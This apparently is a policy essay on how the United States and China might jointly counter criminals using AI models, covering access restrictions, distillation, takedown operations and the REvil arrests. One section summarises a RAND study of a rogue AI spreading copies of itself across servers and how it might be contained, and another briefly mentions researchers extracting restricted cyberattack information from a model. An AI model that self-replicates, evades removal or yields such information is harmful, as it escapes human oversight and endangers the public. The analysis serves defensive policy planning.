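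Institutions in about 15 countries eventually got access, according to *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models in China. Anthropic also presented the project as a reason for the US and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". Chinese users could install the resulting fixes to shared software such as Linux, but the makers of software used mainly in China had no such help. By August, officials in Beijing were worried about what American models could do in a cyberattack, according to *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (The Business Times, 2026).

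American allies then lost access as well. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably tell users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone (Hoefer, 2026). Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to give them restricted information about cyberattacks (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic replied that, in the demonstration it reviewed, the flaws the model found were minor and other public models could find them too.

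Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that the European Union negotiated for weeks to win an offer of access, then lost it within days. On 26 June Washington restored access for a selected group of American companies and agencies, and four days later it lifted the order. The partial release shows why nationality is a poor test, since it favoured American organisations over a Japanese bank's security team that might have been defending against the same criminals.

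Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also questions whether the order was legal. American export rules cover the release of a technology, but someone who sends a prompt to a hosted model never sees its weights. If a court ruled the order illegal on these grounds, Washington would lose a tool it might need to keep a promise to Beijing.

The order also helped the Chinese companies that publish their models. Shares in Z.ai rose over 30% the following Monday, when the company released GLM-5.2. It said that advanced AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment".

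Beijing is therefore unlikely to delay its own companies' releases in return for a promise of early access to American models. American companies could instead offer to use their models to find flaws in open-source software that Chinese programmers maintain, and send those programmers the fixes. No Chinese organisation would need access to the models, and Washington could not take back fixes already delivered. Since October Anthropic has offered qualifying security professionals three levels of access, depending on their work. Judging applicants by their work is better than judging them by nationality, but it would help Chinese defenders only if the company also began to serve customers in China.

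### When the rival is also the target

Most measures that would keep a model from the gang would also hinder Chinese companies, and many American officials want that. The dispute over distillation (training one model on another's answers) shows that the two aims are hard to separate. CNAS cites an estimate that the three laboratories Anthropic accused of distilling Claude collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, or small units of text, from it. DeepSeek's earlier R1 model used an estimated 6.4 billion for one stage of its training. CNAS infers that the copying must have been valuable, but says nobody can measure the gain without training the same model with and without the copied answers.

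In April 2026 a White House memorandum accused entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy AI models, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill to punish them. The essay in Just Security recommends sanctions in three phases. The government would first restrict exports to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. It would then bar American cloud companies from training those companies' models, and sanction individuals and resellers. If the copying continued, the government would freeze the three companies' American assets and cut them off from most business with Americans. The essay acknowledges that Beijing could retaliate by restricting rare earths.

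Moonshot AI makes the leading open-weight model, so sanctioning it would punish a company whose restraint Washington needs. Z.ai has been under export restrictions since January 2025, yet it chose to delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights. Sanctions could still be useful if Washington offered to lift them in return for testing before release. The essay also proposes exempting talks on AI safety from the first phase, and any sanctions should include at least that exemption.

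Identity checks raise a similar problem because distillers and criminals use the same kinds of false accounts and resellers. Ordinary Chinese developers probably use the resellers too, since American companies will not serve them directly. A legal route for verified Chinese customers would leave less legitimate traffic for criminals to hide among. It would also make the models easier to copy, so providers would have to limit how much output each customer could collect. In return, Beijing could close resellers that hide their customers' identities.

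American chip policy has not been consistent either. In January 2026 the Trump administration stopped presuming that it would refuse sales of some advanced chips to China and began deciding case by case. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, called the June order "baffling" because it shut close allies out of Anthropic's models while the government was loosening chip controls on China, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. A Chinese negotiator would struggle to tell which American controls were about safety. The two governments would do better to keep one list for criminal and terrorist access and another for trade disputes, and not to use the first as leverage in the second.

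### What an AI version of Resolution 1540 would require

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) offers a way to extend such controls to other countries. The Council adopted it unanimously, under the part of the UN Charter that lets it bind every member. The resolution does not authorise force. Each state writes and enforces its own laws, which suits powers that will not accept foreign inspectors.

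| Duty under Resolution 1540 | Possible AI version |
|---|---|
| Give no support to non-state actors seeking the weapons | Give criminals and terrorists no models or computing power for listed purposes |
| Outlaw making, acquiring, transferring or financing the weapons | Outlaw stealing or selling restricted weights |
| Account for dangerous materials and secure them | Record who holds restricted weights and test their security |
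| Police borders and illegal trade | Investigate sellers of stolen weights and accounts |
| Control exports and end users | License chips and identify users of powerful hosted models |

States report on their laws to a committee of the Council's members and can ask for help if they need it. By March 2026, almost 22 years after the resolution passed, 185 states had submitted a first report and eight had not, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). A report does not show that a state enforces its laws. The committee had only six of its nine experts, and the United States and Russia disagreed over how much freedom the experts should have.

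An AI version would need a list of restricted abilities that specialists could update every few months, and money for countries that cannot test models themselves. It would also have to avoid a veto. The Council has repeatedly debated AI and held an informal dialogue on it in September 2026, according to *Aware but Unwired* from the NYU Center on International Cooperation.

States may not need a new resolution for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Resolution 1540 already covers technology that could help someone design or produce these weapons, provided that it appears on a national control list. If a government listed the weights of a model able to help make pathogens, it could argue that the existing duties apply to them. This reading would not extend to cyberattacks. The United States would first have to put model weights back on its list, because it withdrew its rule on them in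 May 2025. The Security Council's review of the resolution, due by December 2027, would be a good time to agree on this reading.

### Intercepting chips and rented servers

In December 2002 a Spanish warship stopped the *So San*, a freighter carrying missiles from North Korea to Yemen. The Spanish crew could lawfully board it because no ship of that name appeared in the North Korean register. But nobody had legal authority to seize the missiles, so the ship continued its voyage. The following May, President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which governments use their existing laws to stop weapons cargoes. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) counts 105 participating countries, though the initiative has no treaty or secretariat.

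An interception starts with intelligence about a cargo. Officials then look for a country that has authority over the ship because the ship flies its flag or will enter one of its ports. That country can search the ship and seize whatever its own laws forbid. Officials may use any available violation as grounds to act, even one unrelated to the cargo. The United States has also signed agreements with 11 countries, including Panama and Liberia, where many foreign owners register ships. The agreements typically give the flag country two hours to refuse before Americans may board.

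In October 2003 a German company diverted one of its ships to Italy at American request, and inspectors found uranium centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Officials have called this a success for the Proliferation Security Initiative, but others say it was part of a separate operation. The Congressional Research Service finds little public evidence for measuring the initiative's results, and notes that the initiative does not cover government ships or aircraft.

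Customs officers could stop smuggled chips in the same way, because chips are physical goods that have to be shipped. China is unlikely to help, since it has stayed outside the initiative and many smuggled chips are bound for Chinese companies. It also had the word "interdict" removed from a draft of Resolution 1540. China seems more willing to accept duties on its own territory than a general right to stop other countries' cargoes.

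Model files cross borders without passing through a port, so the powers would have to intercept servers and accounts instead. The country where a server is located would have the role that the flag country has when a ship is stopped. It could agree in advance that, when another country makes a request, its police will order the hosting company to preserve the server's contents and suspend the customer unless the government objects within two hours. The legal grounds might be an ordinary crime, such as renting the server with a stolen credit card. Host countries would fear requests aimed at dissidents or commercial rivals, so each request should include records from at least two victims, and a local judge should be able to reverse the suspension.

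In the server case, the American and Chinese desks could send such a request the evening they matched the attacking addresses, and the servers might be offline before midnight. The gang would lose its machines and perhaps its prepaid rent, but it would still have any copy of the model it kept elsewhere. It would then look for a country that had not signed such an agreement, or one whose government was willing to object on its behalf.

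## What cyber intervention can and cannot do

If the gang's new host country refuses to help, the United States and China could break into the servers themselves. Governments and police forces have used cyber tools against weapons programmes, terrorists and criminals for more than 15 years. These tools differ in what they do and in how the target can recover.

| Effect | Published example | How the target recovers |
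|---|---|---|
| Watching a target | Dutch police monitoring the Hansa drug market, 2017 | Notices and moves |
| Seizing or redirecting its servers | Emotet, LockBit, Operation Endgame | Sets up new servers |
| Removing malicious software from victims' machines | PlugX, 2024–25 | Infects the machines again |
| Corrupting or deleting data | US operation against Islamic State propaganda, 2016 | Restores a backup |
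| Damaging equipment | Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | Repairs or replaces the machines |

Disrupting a target usually requires monitoring it first, because an operation that misses the target's spare servers achieves little. Monitoring alone does not stop an attack. It can also follow another operation. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) describes how users of the online market AlphaBay moved to Hansa after police closed AlphaBay, not knowing that Dutch police were monitoring Hansa's server.

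Deleting data works only if the target has no copy elsewhere. In November 2016, US Cyber Command deleted files and locked accounts that the Islamic State used for propaganda. American officers later said this had badly weakened the group's media operation within six months. Other officials told reporters that the militants had restored some of the material or moved it to new servers.

### Stuxnet and Iran's centrifuges

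The Stuxnet program damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz by changing how fast they spun while the plant's operators saw normal readings. It is widely attributed to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted responsibility.

In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, thought Stuxnet might be the reason. Iran's production of enriched uranium nevertheless rose in 2010. Officials in the Obama administration estimated that the programme had lost 18 months to two years, but some outside analysts doubted that it had lost much time. Even by the higher estimate, years of preparation by two of the most capable intelligence services in the world only delayed the programme.

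Stuxnet had some lasting effect because centrifuges are hard to make. The closest equivalent in AI would be a state's data centre full of chips that the state could not easily replace. If a gang rented its servers, damaging them would hurt their owner more than the gang.

### Emotet's ten-month absence

Emotet was malicious software that infected computers through email attachments. Its operators sold other criminals access to those computers, and these criminals used it to steal data or demand ransoms. In January 2021, police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Germany, France, Lithuania, Ukraine, Britain, Canada and the United States took control of its network of several hundred servers, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021).

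The Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that Emotet infected about 1.6 million computers in the nine and a half months before the operation. Police used Emotet's update system to send these computers a file that cut them off from the criminals. The file did not remove other malicious software that Emotet had already installed. American officials also warned authorities in more than 50 countries that criminals were using servers there, many without their owners' knowledge.

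On 25 April police removed Emotet from the infected machines. Emotet returned in November, almost ten months after the January takedown, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021). TrickBot, another criminal network, had reinstalled Emotet on computers it still controlled.

TrickBot had also survived a takedown. Security companies disabled 94% of its core servers in October 2020, but Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues found more than 140,000 new victims over the next 11 months. Police had shut down Emotet almost completely, but TrickBot, one of its business partners, was still able to rebuild it.

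Ten months is still a good result for such an operation. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) describes an earlier study which found that most takedowns had little effect on spam after six weeks. The effects lasted longest when the authorities seized something.

### LockBit's lost reputation

LockBit supplied nearly 200 affiliates with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The affiliates attacked more than 2,500 organisations between 2020 and 2024 and extorted over $500 million, according to SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026).

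In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency took over LockBit's systems, working with the FBI and partners from nine other countries. The agency's *International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group* lists 28 affiliate servers taken down, more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts frozen and two people arrested, in Poland and Ukraine. Investigators also obtained over 1,000 keys for unlocking victims' files. The keys were a lasting gain because LockBit could not make them useless by replacing its servers.

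The police then used LockBit's own website to show affiliates that they were no longer anonymous and to reveal that the group had kept stolen data after victims paid to have it deleted. A group that depends on partners needs longer to regain their trust than to rent new servers.

LockBit soon had a new website, though Akamai's *Learning from the LockBit Takedown* notes that it was less active than before. LockBit also survived what Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2025* called the "final blow", a leak of its internal data by unknown hackers in May 2025. Its administrator, who was still free, released a new version that September, and it soon had more than 15 confirmed victims, according to Check Point's *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2025*.

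The takedown therefore weakened LockBit for at least a year and a half. It did less to reduce ransomware overall, probably because affiliates could join other groups. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) counts 2,122 victims in the first quarter of 2026, the second-highest first-quarter figure on record, and attributes 71% of them to the ten largest groups.

### Operation Endgame's repeated takedowns

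Operation Endgame targets the software criminals use to break into computers before stealing data or installing ransomware. Police from Europe and North America, later joined by Australian police, have carried out several rounds since May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported the results of the first round, and Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, published later results in *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025), *Authorities continue to protect citizens from cybercriminals during major malware operation* (2025) and *Operation Endgame continues* (2026).

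| Round | Servers taken down | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | More than 100 | Over 2,000 domains seized, four arrests |
| May 2025 | More than 300 | 20 arrest warrants, over €3 million seized |
| November 2025 | 1,025 | 20 domains seized, one arrest |
| June 2026 | 326 | 142 domains disabled, 27 million sets of stolen data recovered |

Some malware has come back after a takedown. *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* (Riehle, 2025) records that the operation's May 2025 round disabled a program called DanaBot, but CERT-EU, the EU's cybersecurity service, reports that it returned six months later. The same round also hit TrickBot, more than four years after its first takedown.

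In the June 2026 round, police faced a problem that is likely to be common with AI. Two of the targeted programs, Amadey and StealC, had no central system to seize because each criminal customer ran separate servers. The security company ESET identified 53 groups of these servers for Amadey and 73 for StealC, according to CyberInsider. Police could disable many servers at once, but any group they missed could keep running without the others.

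Endgame's main strength is probably repetition. Check Point Research credited such operations with reducing ransomware attacks in mid-2025, but the figures for early 2026 were high, so the reduction seems not to have lasted.

### Removing PlugX from victims' computers

PlugX is malicious software that lets hackers control a computer and steal information from it. The American Justice Department says the Chinese government paid a hacking group, Mustang Panda, to develop one version. The French security company Sekoia.io discovered that a command could make this version delete itself, and led an international clean-up with French police.

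The FBI first tested the deletion commands to make sure they would not collect victims' information or affect anything else on their computers. It then deleted the PlugX malware from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States under nine court warrants, the first from August 2024 and the last expiring on 3 January 2025. Most owners had not known about the infection, and the FBI arranged for their internet providers to tell them.

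It is unclear how many infected machines the FBI missed. One computer can use many internet addresses over time, so we can't conclude that the FBI missed nine machines in ten from a reader's comment under Schneier's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025), which compares the number cleaned with 45,000 American addresses. This version of PlugX also spread through USB drives, so an infected drive could bring it back.

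Removing malicious software in this way helps the victims directly, and each country can authorise the work on its own territory. A joint American and Chinese clean-up would have to start with software that neither government's hackers use, which rules out PlugX.

### What carries over to AI

A gang that uses AI still needs servers, internet access, accounts and usually stolen passwords. Investigators can seize or disrupt all of these, much as they did with LockBit. They may also find the instructions given to the AI agent and a list of its victims, which would help banks that have not yet noticed an intruder.

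The gang may not own or even rent the servers. Morris's *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks* reports that Google has seen a China-linked group install open models on cloud networks it had broken into. This let the group use its victims' computing power and avoid the monitoring on commercial AI services. Shutting down such a network could hurt the victim more than the hackers. Telling the owner, or removing only the hackers' software as the FBI did with PlugX, would usually be better.

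Attacks are also getting faster. Google says some hacking campaigns now take less than six hours, far less time than police needed to prepare any of the operations above. Investigators could rarely stop an attack that fast, but they could still prevent the next one if the gang kept using the same servers.

Erasing the model is usually pointless if its weights are public. The gang could download a one-terabyte model again in a little over two hours on a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Corrupting the file wouldn't help much either, because the gang could compare it with the published original and replace it. Erasing a model makes sense only when copies are scarce, as they may be soon after a theft or when the gang has made its own modified version.

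### The odds of erasing every copy

Suppose thieves have ten independent copies of a stolen model, and investigators have a 90% chance of finding and erasing each one. The chance that they erase all ten is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

or about 35%. On average one copy survives, and the thieves need only one.

| Number of copies | Chance of erasing all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 50 | 0.5% |

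To have a 90% chance of erasing all ten copies, investigators would need about a 99% chance of erasing each one. They could also search twice. If the second search were as good as the first and independent of it, their overall chance would rise from 35% to about 90%, as long as the thieves made no new copies between searches. If one copy survived and the thieves turned it into ten again, the second search would have only a 35% chance of success.

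In practice, the chances of erasing each copy are rarely independent. If the thieves keep all ten with the same hosting company, investigators who find one will probably find the rest, and the chance of erasing everything could be close to 90%. If one copy is on a disconnected drive, cyber tools can't reach it, so the chance is zero. Investigators won't know which case applies because they can't be sure they have found every copy.

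Cyber intervention is most useful in the first hours after a model is stolen, when there may be only one copy to erase. Later, the two powers could reasonably aim to disrupt the people using the model, but they should not promise each other to recover it.

### RAND's study of an uncontrolled AI system

An AI system that copied itself from server to server would leave scattered copies to remove, and it could react to each attempt to remove them. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) asks what the United States could do if such a system spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. He considers three options that could have global reach and that the US government might be able to carry out alone at short notice.

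One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth to damage electronics on the ground with an electromagnetic pulse. A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, spaced out to let the atmosphere recover after each. The effect on computers is highly uncertain. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, and data centres may be well shielded. The pulse might do more damage to the power grid than to computers, and people would need the grid too. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

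Vermeer also considers shutting down the internet to stop the AI system from spreading and its copies from coordinating. The United States might find it easiest to disable the service that turns website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters there. But a capable AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. Stopping traffic between networks would require control of large companies in many countries, and physically disconnecting the internet would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and some 600 undersea cables. Any of these measures could cripple banking, public safety and other essential services. They would also only contain the AI system, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

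The remaining option is to use other AI tools against the rogue system. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would spread through computers and use up the processing power the system needs, and "hunter/killer AI", which would find and delete it. The hunter could run on whole data centres, while the rogue system might have only the machines it had broken into. But the hunter might lose if it were tightly restricted, and giving it enough independence to win might let it escape human control too. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, but they are still speculative.

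He concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI system that has already spread worldwide, so preventing such a crisis matters most, and governments should plan together before one occurs. His pessimism applies mainly to a country acting alone and late. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and thinks that partners that have planned in advance could respond quickly in their own territories.

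This is a strong argument for the United States and China to plan together, since they host most of the world's large AI data centres. Each could prepare to isolate or switch off its own data centres without needing access to the other's. They would need to agree on what evidence justifies a shutdown, because neither would want to switch off its data centres while its rival's kept running.

### Arrests, sanctions, hosting and payments

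Cyber intervention has to be compared with less intrusive ways of stopping the same people, such as seizing their web domains. The best evidence comes from seizures against services that charge a fee to flood a website with traffic until it stops working. The FBI and its partners seized 49 of these services' domains in December 2022 and 13 more in May 2023. Vu and colleagues found that over half of the first group returned, typically within a day, and all of the second group returned, typically within two. The revived sites lost 80 to 90% of their visitors. The first seizures reduced attacks worldwide by 20 to 40%, but for six weeks at most, and the second had hardly any effect.

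A much cheaper measure worked better for a time. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning that these services were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks on other countries continued to rise, but the benefit disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. Such warnings may deter teenagers who want to disrupt an online game but are unlikely to deter a gang that robs banks.

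Cutting off payments can also hurt these attack services. When PayPal closed accounts linked to them in 2017, their revenue fell considerably until they switched to cryptocurrency. Cutting off hosting also works until the customer finds another host. Both measures are fairly cheap, and a company can usually reverse a mistake by reopening the account.

Arrests can disrupt a gang for longer, because it cannot copy a skilled member as it copies a model. Vu and colleagues caution that arresting individuals may do little in a large criminal market, where competitors take over their customers. Arrests would probably be more effective against a small gang that depends on a few people, but they require a government willing to make them. In May 2024 the United States, Britain and Australia identified LockBit's administrator as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, and sanctioned him. This made it legally risky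 for victims to pay LockBit, but Khoroshev remained free and the group returned.

These measures would have little effect on an AI system acting for itself. Police cannot arrest it, and *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that it might be impossible to deter or threaten. Governments could still deny it hosting and power, and cyber intervention might help them reach copies on machines whose owners were unaware of them.

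Quick server closures by hosting companies can keep a gang offline for more of the time than joint cyber interventions, which are more powerful but slower to prepare. Suppose each joint intervention takes 20 weeks to prepare and keeps the gang offline for six. The gang is then offline for 6 of every 26 weeks, or 23% of the time. If hosting companies instead take one day to find and close the gang's servers, and the gang takes two days to replace them, it is offline for two days in every three, or 67% of the time. These figures are assumptions, but they show why the two powers should try hosting companies first wherever those companies will cooperate.

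Cyber intervention is the better choice when attacks are continuing, the host country cannot or will not act, and the target relies on machines or information it cannot quickly replace. It can also be justified when the target's servers hold something victims need, such as keys to unlock their files, or when malicious software remains on computers whose owners the authorities cannot reach in time.

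The server case meets only some of these conditions. The attacks are continuing and the new host country refuses to help, but the gang can rent other machines within days. The two powers would therefore gain more by secretly reading the servers' data before disrupting them. Payment records could identify a gang member who travels to a country willing to make an arrest, and connection records could reveal the gang's spare servers. The operation would also be harder than most of those described here. Against Emotet, for instance, police had legal authority over the servers they changed because the servers were in their own countries.

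## Planning a cyber operation with a rival power

How the United States and China divide the work determines what they would have to tell each other before acting against the gang's new servers. The table lists the options in order of how much trust they require between the two countries.

| Form of cooperation | What the partner learns | What can stay hidden | Closest precedent between rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
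| Standing aside | That an operation is coming, and roughly where | Exact timing, method and sources | None known; Khrushchev was not interested in 1963 |
| Passing on a tip | A suspect or server, and hints about the source | How the sender knows | Brezhnev's warning in 1977; American tips to Russia in 2021 |
| Acting in parallel at home | The targets and the timing | Methods, and most of what each side finds | Russia's arrests of REvil members in 2022 |
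| Dividing foreign targets | Which servers the other side can reach | How it gets in | None known |
| Running one operation together | Tools, staff and working habits | Unrelated operations | A police raid in Dubai in 2026, but no cyber operation |

A power that stands aside promises not to warn the target, interfere or retaliate. The acting power might say only that it plans to act against a particular gang in a particular country within a month. This notice also helps prevent accidents. If Chinese intelligence were already reading the gang's servers, an American operation could alert the gang and end the surveillance.

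A tip reveals more about how it was obtained, especially if it contains a name, because few sources might know it. Parallel action also depends on timing, since a partner that moves a day late gives the gang a day's warning. Dividing foreign targets exposes each side's abilities. If Beijing offers to handle a server in a particular country, Washington learns that Beijing probably has access there. In a fully joint operation, each side reveals tools it may want to use again, possibly against the other, which is a lot to give up to stop a gang of bank robbers.

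A partner can also make success less likely. Suppose the United States has a 60% chance of copying the gang's records alone and an 80% chance with Chinese help, but there is a 30% chance that someone on the Chinese side warns the gang and ruins the operation. The chance of success together is then 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%, which is worse than acting alone. Cooperation improves the odds only if

chance of a leak < 1 − (chance alone ÷ chance together),

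which is 25% here. If the chance alone were only 20%, the United States could accept any risk of a leak below 75%. Close cooperation therefore makes most sense when neither power could do the job by itself. Otherwise, one should act and the other stand aside.

### How Russia came to arrest REvil members

The most complete precedent for rivals working together against cybercriminals began in May 2021, when a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline caused fuel shortages in the eastern United States. American officials suspected criminals in Russia but did not think the Russian government was involved, so they could ask Moscow for help without accusing it of the attack.

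President Biden met Vladimir Putin in Geneva on 16 June, asked him to act against ransomware groups, and gave him a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that should be off limits. They set up a group of experts under the White House and Russia's Security Council. The group had met online four times by mid-July, according to Shakirov in *Mutual Warning*. Washington wanted arrests, while Moscow wanted broader talks that would also cover protecting military command systems from hacking. American intelligence agencies had to debate which information about suspects they could hand over. Oleg Khramov, who led the Russian team, thought Washington mainly wanted to show voters that it had made Russia act.

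By September the two governments had revived a 1999 treaty on legal assistance and a communication line between their computer emergency teams, according to PIR Center's *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy* (2024), a Russian account. They also exchanged lists of critical infrastructure.

The United States was meanwhile acting against the ransomware group REvil with a friendlier partner. *REvil Is Down* (Alperovitch and Ward, 2021) describes how an allied intelligence service secretly broke into the group's servers and obtained a key for unlocking victims' files. In October, US Cyber Command used information from that intrusion to block REvil's extortion website. REvil then searched its servers, found the earlier break-in and shut down because its members feared that someone had identified them. Exposing the surveillance through the disruption worked well against REvil, but it could be a serious loss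 for a rival if the surveillance were its own and it had not agreed to give it up.

On 14 January 2022, Russia's security service, the FSB, arrested 14 people it linked to REvil. It searched more than two dozen addresses and seized 426 million roubles, €500,000, over $600,000 and 20 expensive cars, according to Krebs on Security (2022). The FSB said it had acted on an American request and had told Washington the results. Each country acted under its own laws, and an American official confirmed in the White House's *Background press call by a senior administration official on cybersecurity* (2022) that Washington had shared information about individuals in Russia. The official also said that one of those arrested was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack.

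Russia had about 100,000 troops near Ukraine at the time. Alperovitch called the arrests "ransomware diplomacy", a signal that Russia would keep helping only if Washington did not impose severe sanctions. The White House official said the administration saw no connection with Ukraine, but would not speak for the Kremlin's motives.

### What became of the defendants

Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks after the arrests. In March the White House left the expert group, according to Khramov in TASS's *US not cooperating with Russia’s Security Council on cybersecurity since 2022*. He had earlier complained that the White House also closed the communication channel after Moscow proposed joint measures to protect infrastructure.

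By May 2022, Russian prosecutors could accuse the suspects only of using card details stolen from two Mexicans living in the United States, according to a Russian newspaper report summarised in CyberScoop's *REvil prosecutions reach a ‘dead end,’ Russian media reports* (2022). One defence lawyer suggested that the hackers work for Russia's security services instead. Russian officials blamed Washington for not sending enough evidence. This may have been an excuse, since American officials have long argued that Russia could pursue its cybercriminals if it wanted to. But Shakirov told CyberScoop that Russian investigators would have needed more evidence from the Americans or the victims, because the attacks had not targeted Russian organisations.

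Only eight of the 14 came to court. In October 2024 four of them were sentenced to between four and a half and six years for crimes related to hacking and money laundering, according to The Record's *Four REvil members sentenced to more than four years in prison*. The other four were sentenced to five years in June 2025, but the court released them immediately because of the time they had already spent in detention. These four were convicted of payment card fraud, not ransomware, according to The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025).

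The REvil case shows that a rival will sometimes arrest its own citizens on a tip, but it is much weaker evidence that rivals can complete a prosecution. Information that identifies a suspect is often not enough to convict one, and in that case the channel for sending more information closed within weeks. If the United States and China ever plan to arrest members of the gang, they should exchange admissible evidence before the arrests.

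Khramov said in December 2025 that cooperation could resume under the 1999 treaty if Washington wanted it, according to Interfax's *Russia-U.S. cybersecurity cooperation could resume with relevant resolve from Washington* (2025). The treaty had outlasted the expert group but was of little use while the two governments were not speaking.

### How friends do it

Polish police arrested another REvil member, Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian who had attacked customers of the software company Kaseya. Poland extradited him to the United States, where a court sentenced him in 2024 to more than 13 years in prison. No president had to negotiate this case, because an extradition treaty and the two countries' courts already provided a way to handle it.

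Friendly governments also have institutions that organise the work. Prosecutors at Eurojust can form joint investigation teams, whose members share evidence directly instead of sending a formal request for each item. Europol, the EU's police agency, helps coordinate arrests, such as those of people linked to REvil in Romania and Kuwait. In October 2021 the United States brought together more than 30 countries and the EU to discuss ransomware. India, Australia, Britain and Germany each led part of the work, according to the White House's *Background press call on the virtual Counter Ransomware Initiative meeting* (2021). The United States did not invite Russia, with which it had a separate channel. But Pérez-Alonso (2026), in *Is the Counter Ransomware Initiative Keeping Up With Ransomware?*, questions whether the group has enough momentum after a quiet meeting in Singapore in October 2026.

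The United States and China have had a legal assistance agreement since 2001, but they have no extradition treaty. Their plan for each joint operation would have to specify much of what friendly countries leave to institutions, such as who may use the evidence and who can stop the operation.

The United States and China have recently begun cooperating on ordinary policing. In May 2026, American, Chinese and Dubai police carried out their first joint operation, against online fraud centres in Dubai. China's police ministry reported nine sites and 276 suspects, while the FBI reported 300 arrests, $300 million seized and thousands of trafficked workers freed, according to *“前所未有”！涉及中国，FBI局长最新表态* (2026) in 环球时报, the Chinese edition of Global Times. Reuters' *Under Patel, FBI forges unprecedented law enforcement ties with China, Russia* (2026) reports that Chinese officers have also visited the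 United States to work on cases, and that FBI agents have gone to China.

The Dubai raid is the best precedent for the server case because two rivals acted together in a third state against criminals who threatened both. But the host agreed and its own police took part, and neither side had to reveal a hacking tool. Even so, Raw Story's *Kash Patel shrugs off spy risk after forging FBI partnerships with 'enemies'* (2026) reports that American counterintelligence specialists were alarmed by the access given to Chinese officials. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, replied that careful management could contain the risk, according to *美FBI局长称已与中俄建立前所未有执法合作关系* (2026) from Sputnik's Chinese service (俄罗斯卫星通讯社).

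### A draft treaty that allows sabotage

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose written rules for intervention. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that believes humanity may not survive superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict some AI research and the training of powerful models. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

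Article XII of the draft lets any member take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that someone, inside or outside the coalition, is developing superintelligence or is about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and even military strikes. Except in an emergency, members should first try milder measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The action must be necessary and proportionate and not become a pretext for seizing territory or changing a government. As soon as security permits, the acting state must publicly state its purpose, the targeted activities and assets, and when it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate, and an Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

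The gang probably wouldn't break any of the draft's main rules, because the draft mostly restricts the development of new AI and lets people keep using existing models. But several of Article XII's conditions would suit a much smaller agreement on criminals. The most useful are the evidence requirement, the list of milder measures to try first, the published stopping conditions and the later review. The promise not to retaliate formally commits a power to standing aside, so the two powers could also adopt it without sharing any tools.

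Other parts would need to be stricter. Article XII lets one member act without the others' approval, but an operation in the name of both powers should need the consent of both. Members must limit harm to civilians only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which would excuse almost any harm. The acting state can decide for itself that the threat is over. The reviewing council would begin with only two members, the United States and China, so each would be reviewing its own actions or its partner's. A promise between the two would also not bind the country where the servers are.

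Scher and colleagues argue that spelling out such powers strengthens deterrence and makes abuse easier to prevent. The precedents they cite include Stuxnet, American and Israeli air strikes on Iran in 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These show that states sometimes use sabotage or force against weapons programmes, but no rival power took part in any of them. Joint US-Chinese approval of sabotage is still only a proposal.

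### What companies can contribute

Companies hold much of the evidence. A hosting company knows which account rented a server and how the customer paid. An AI company has a record of requests to its hosted models. In the White House's 2021 briefing on ransomware, an official said the best insights often came from private firms that monitor networks.

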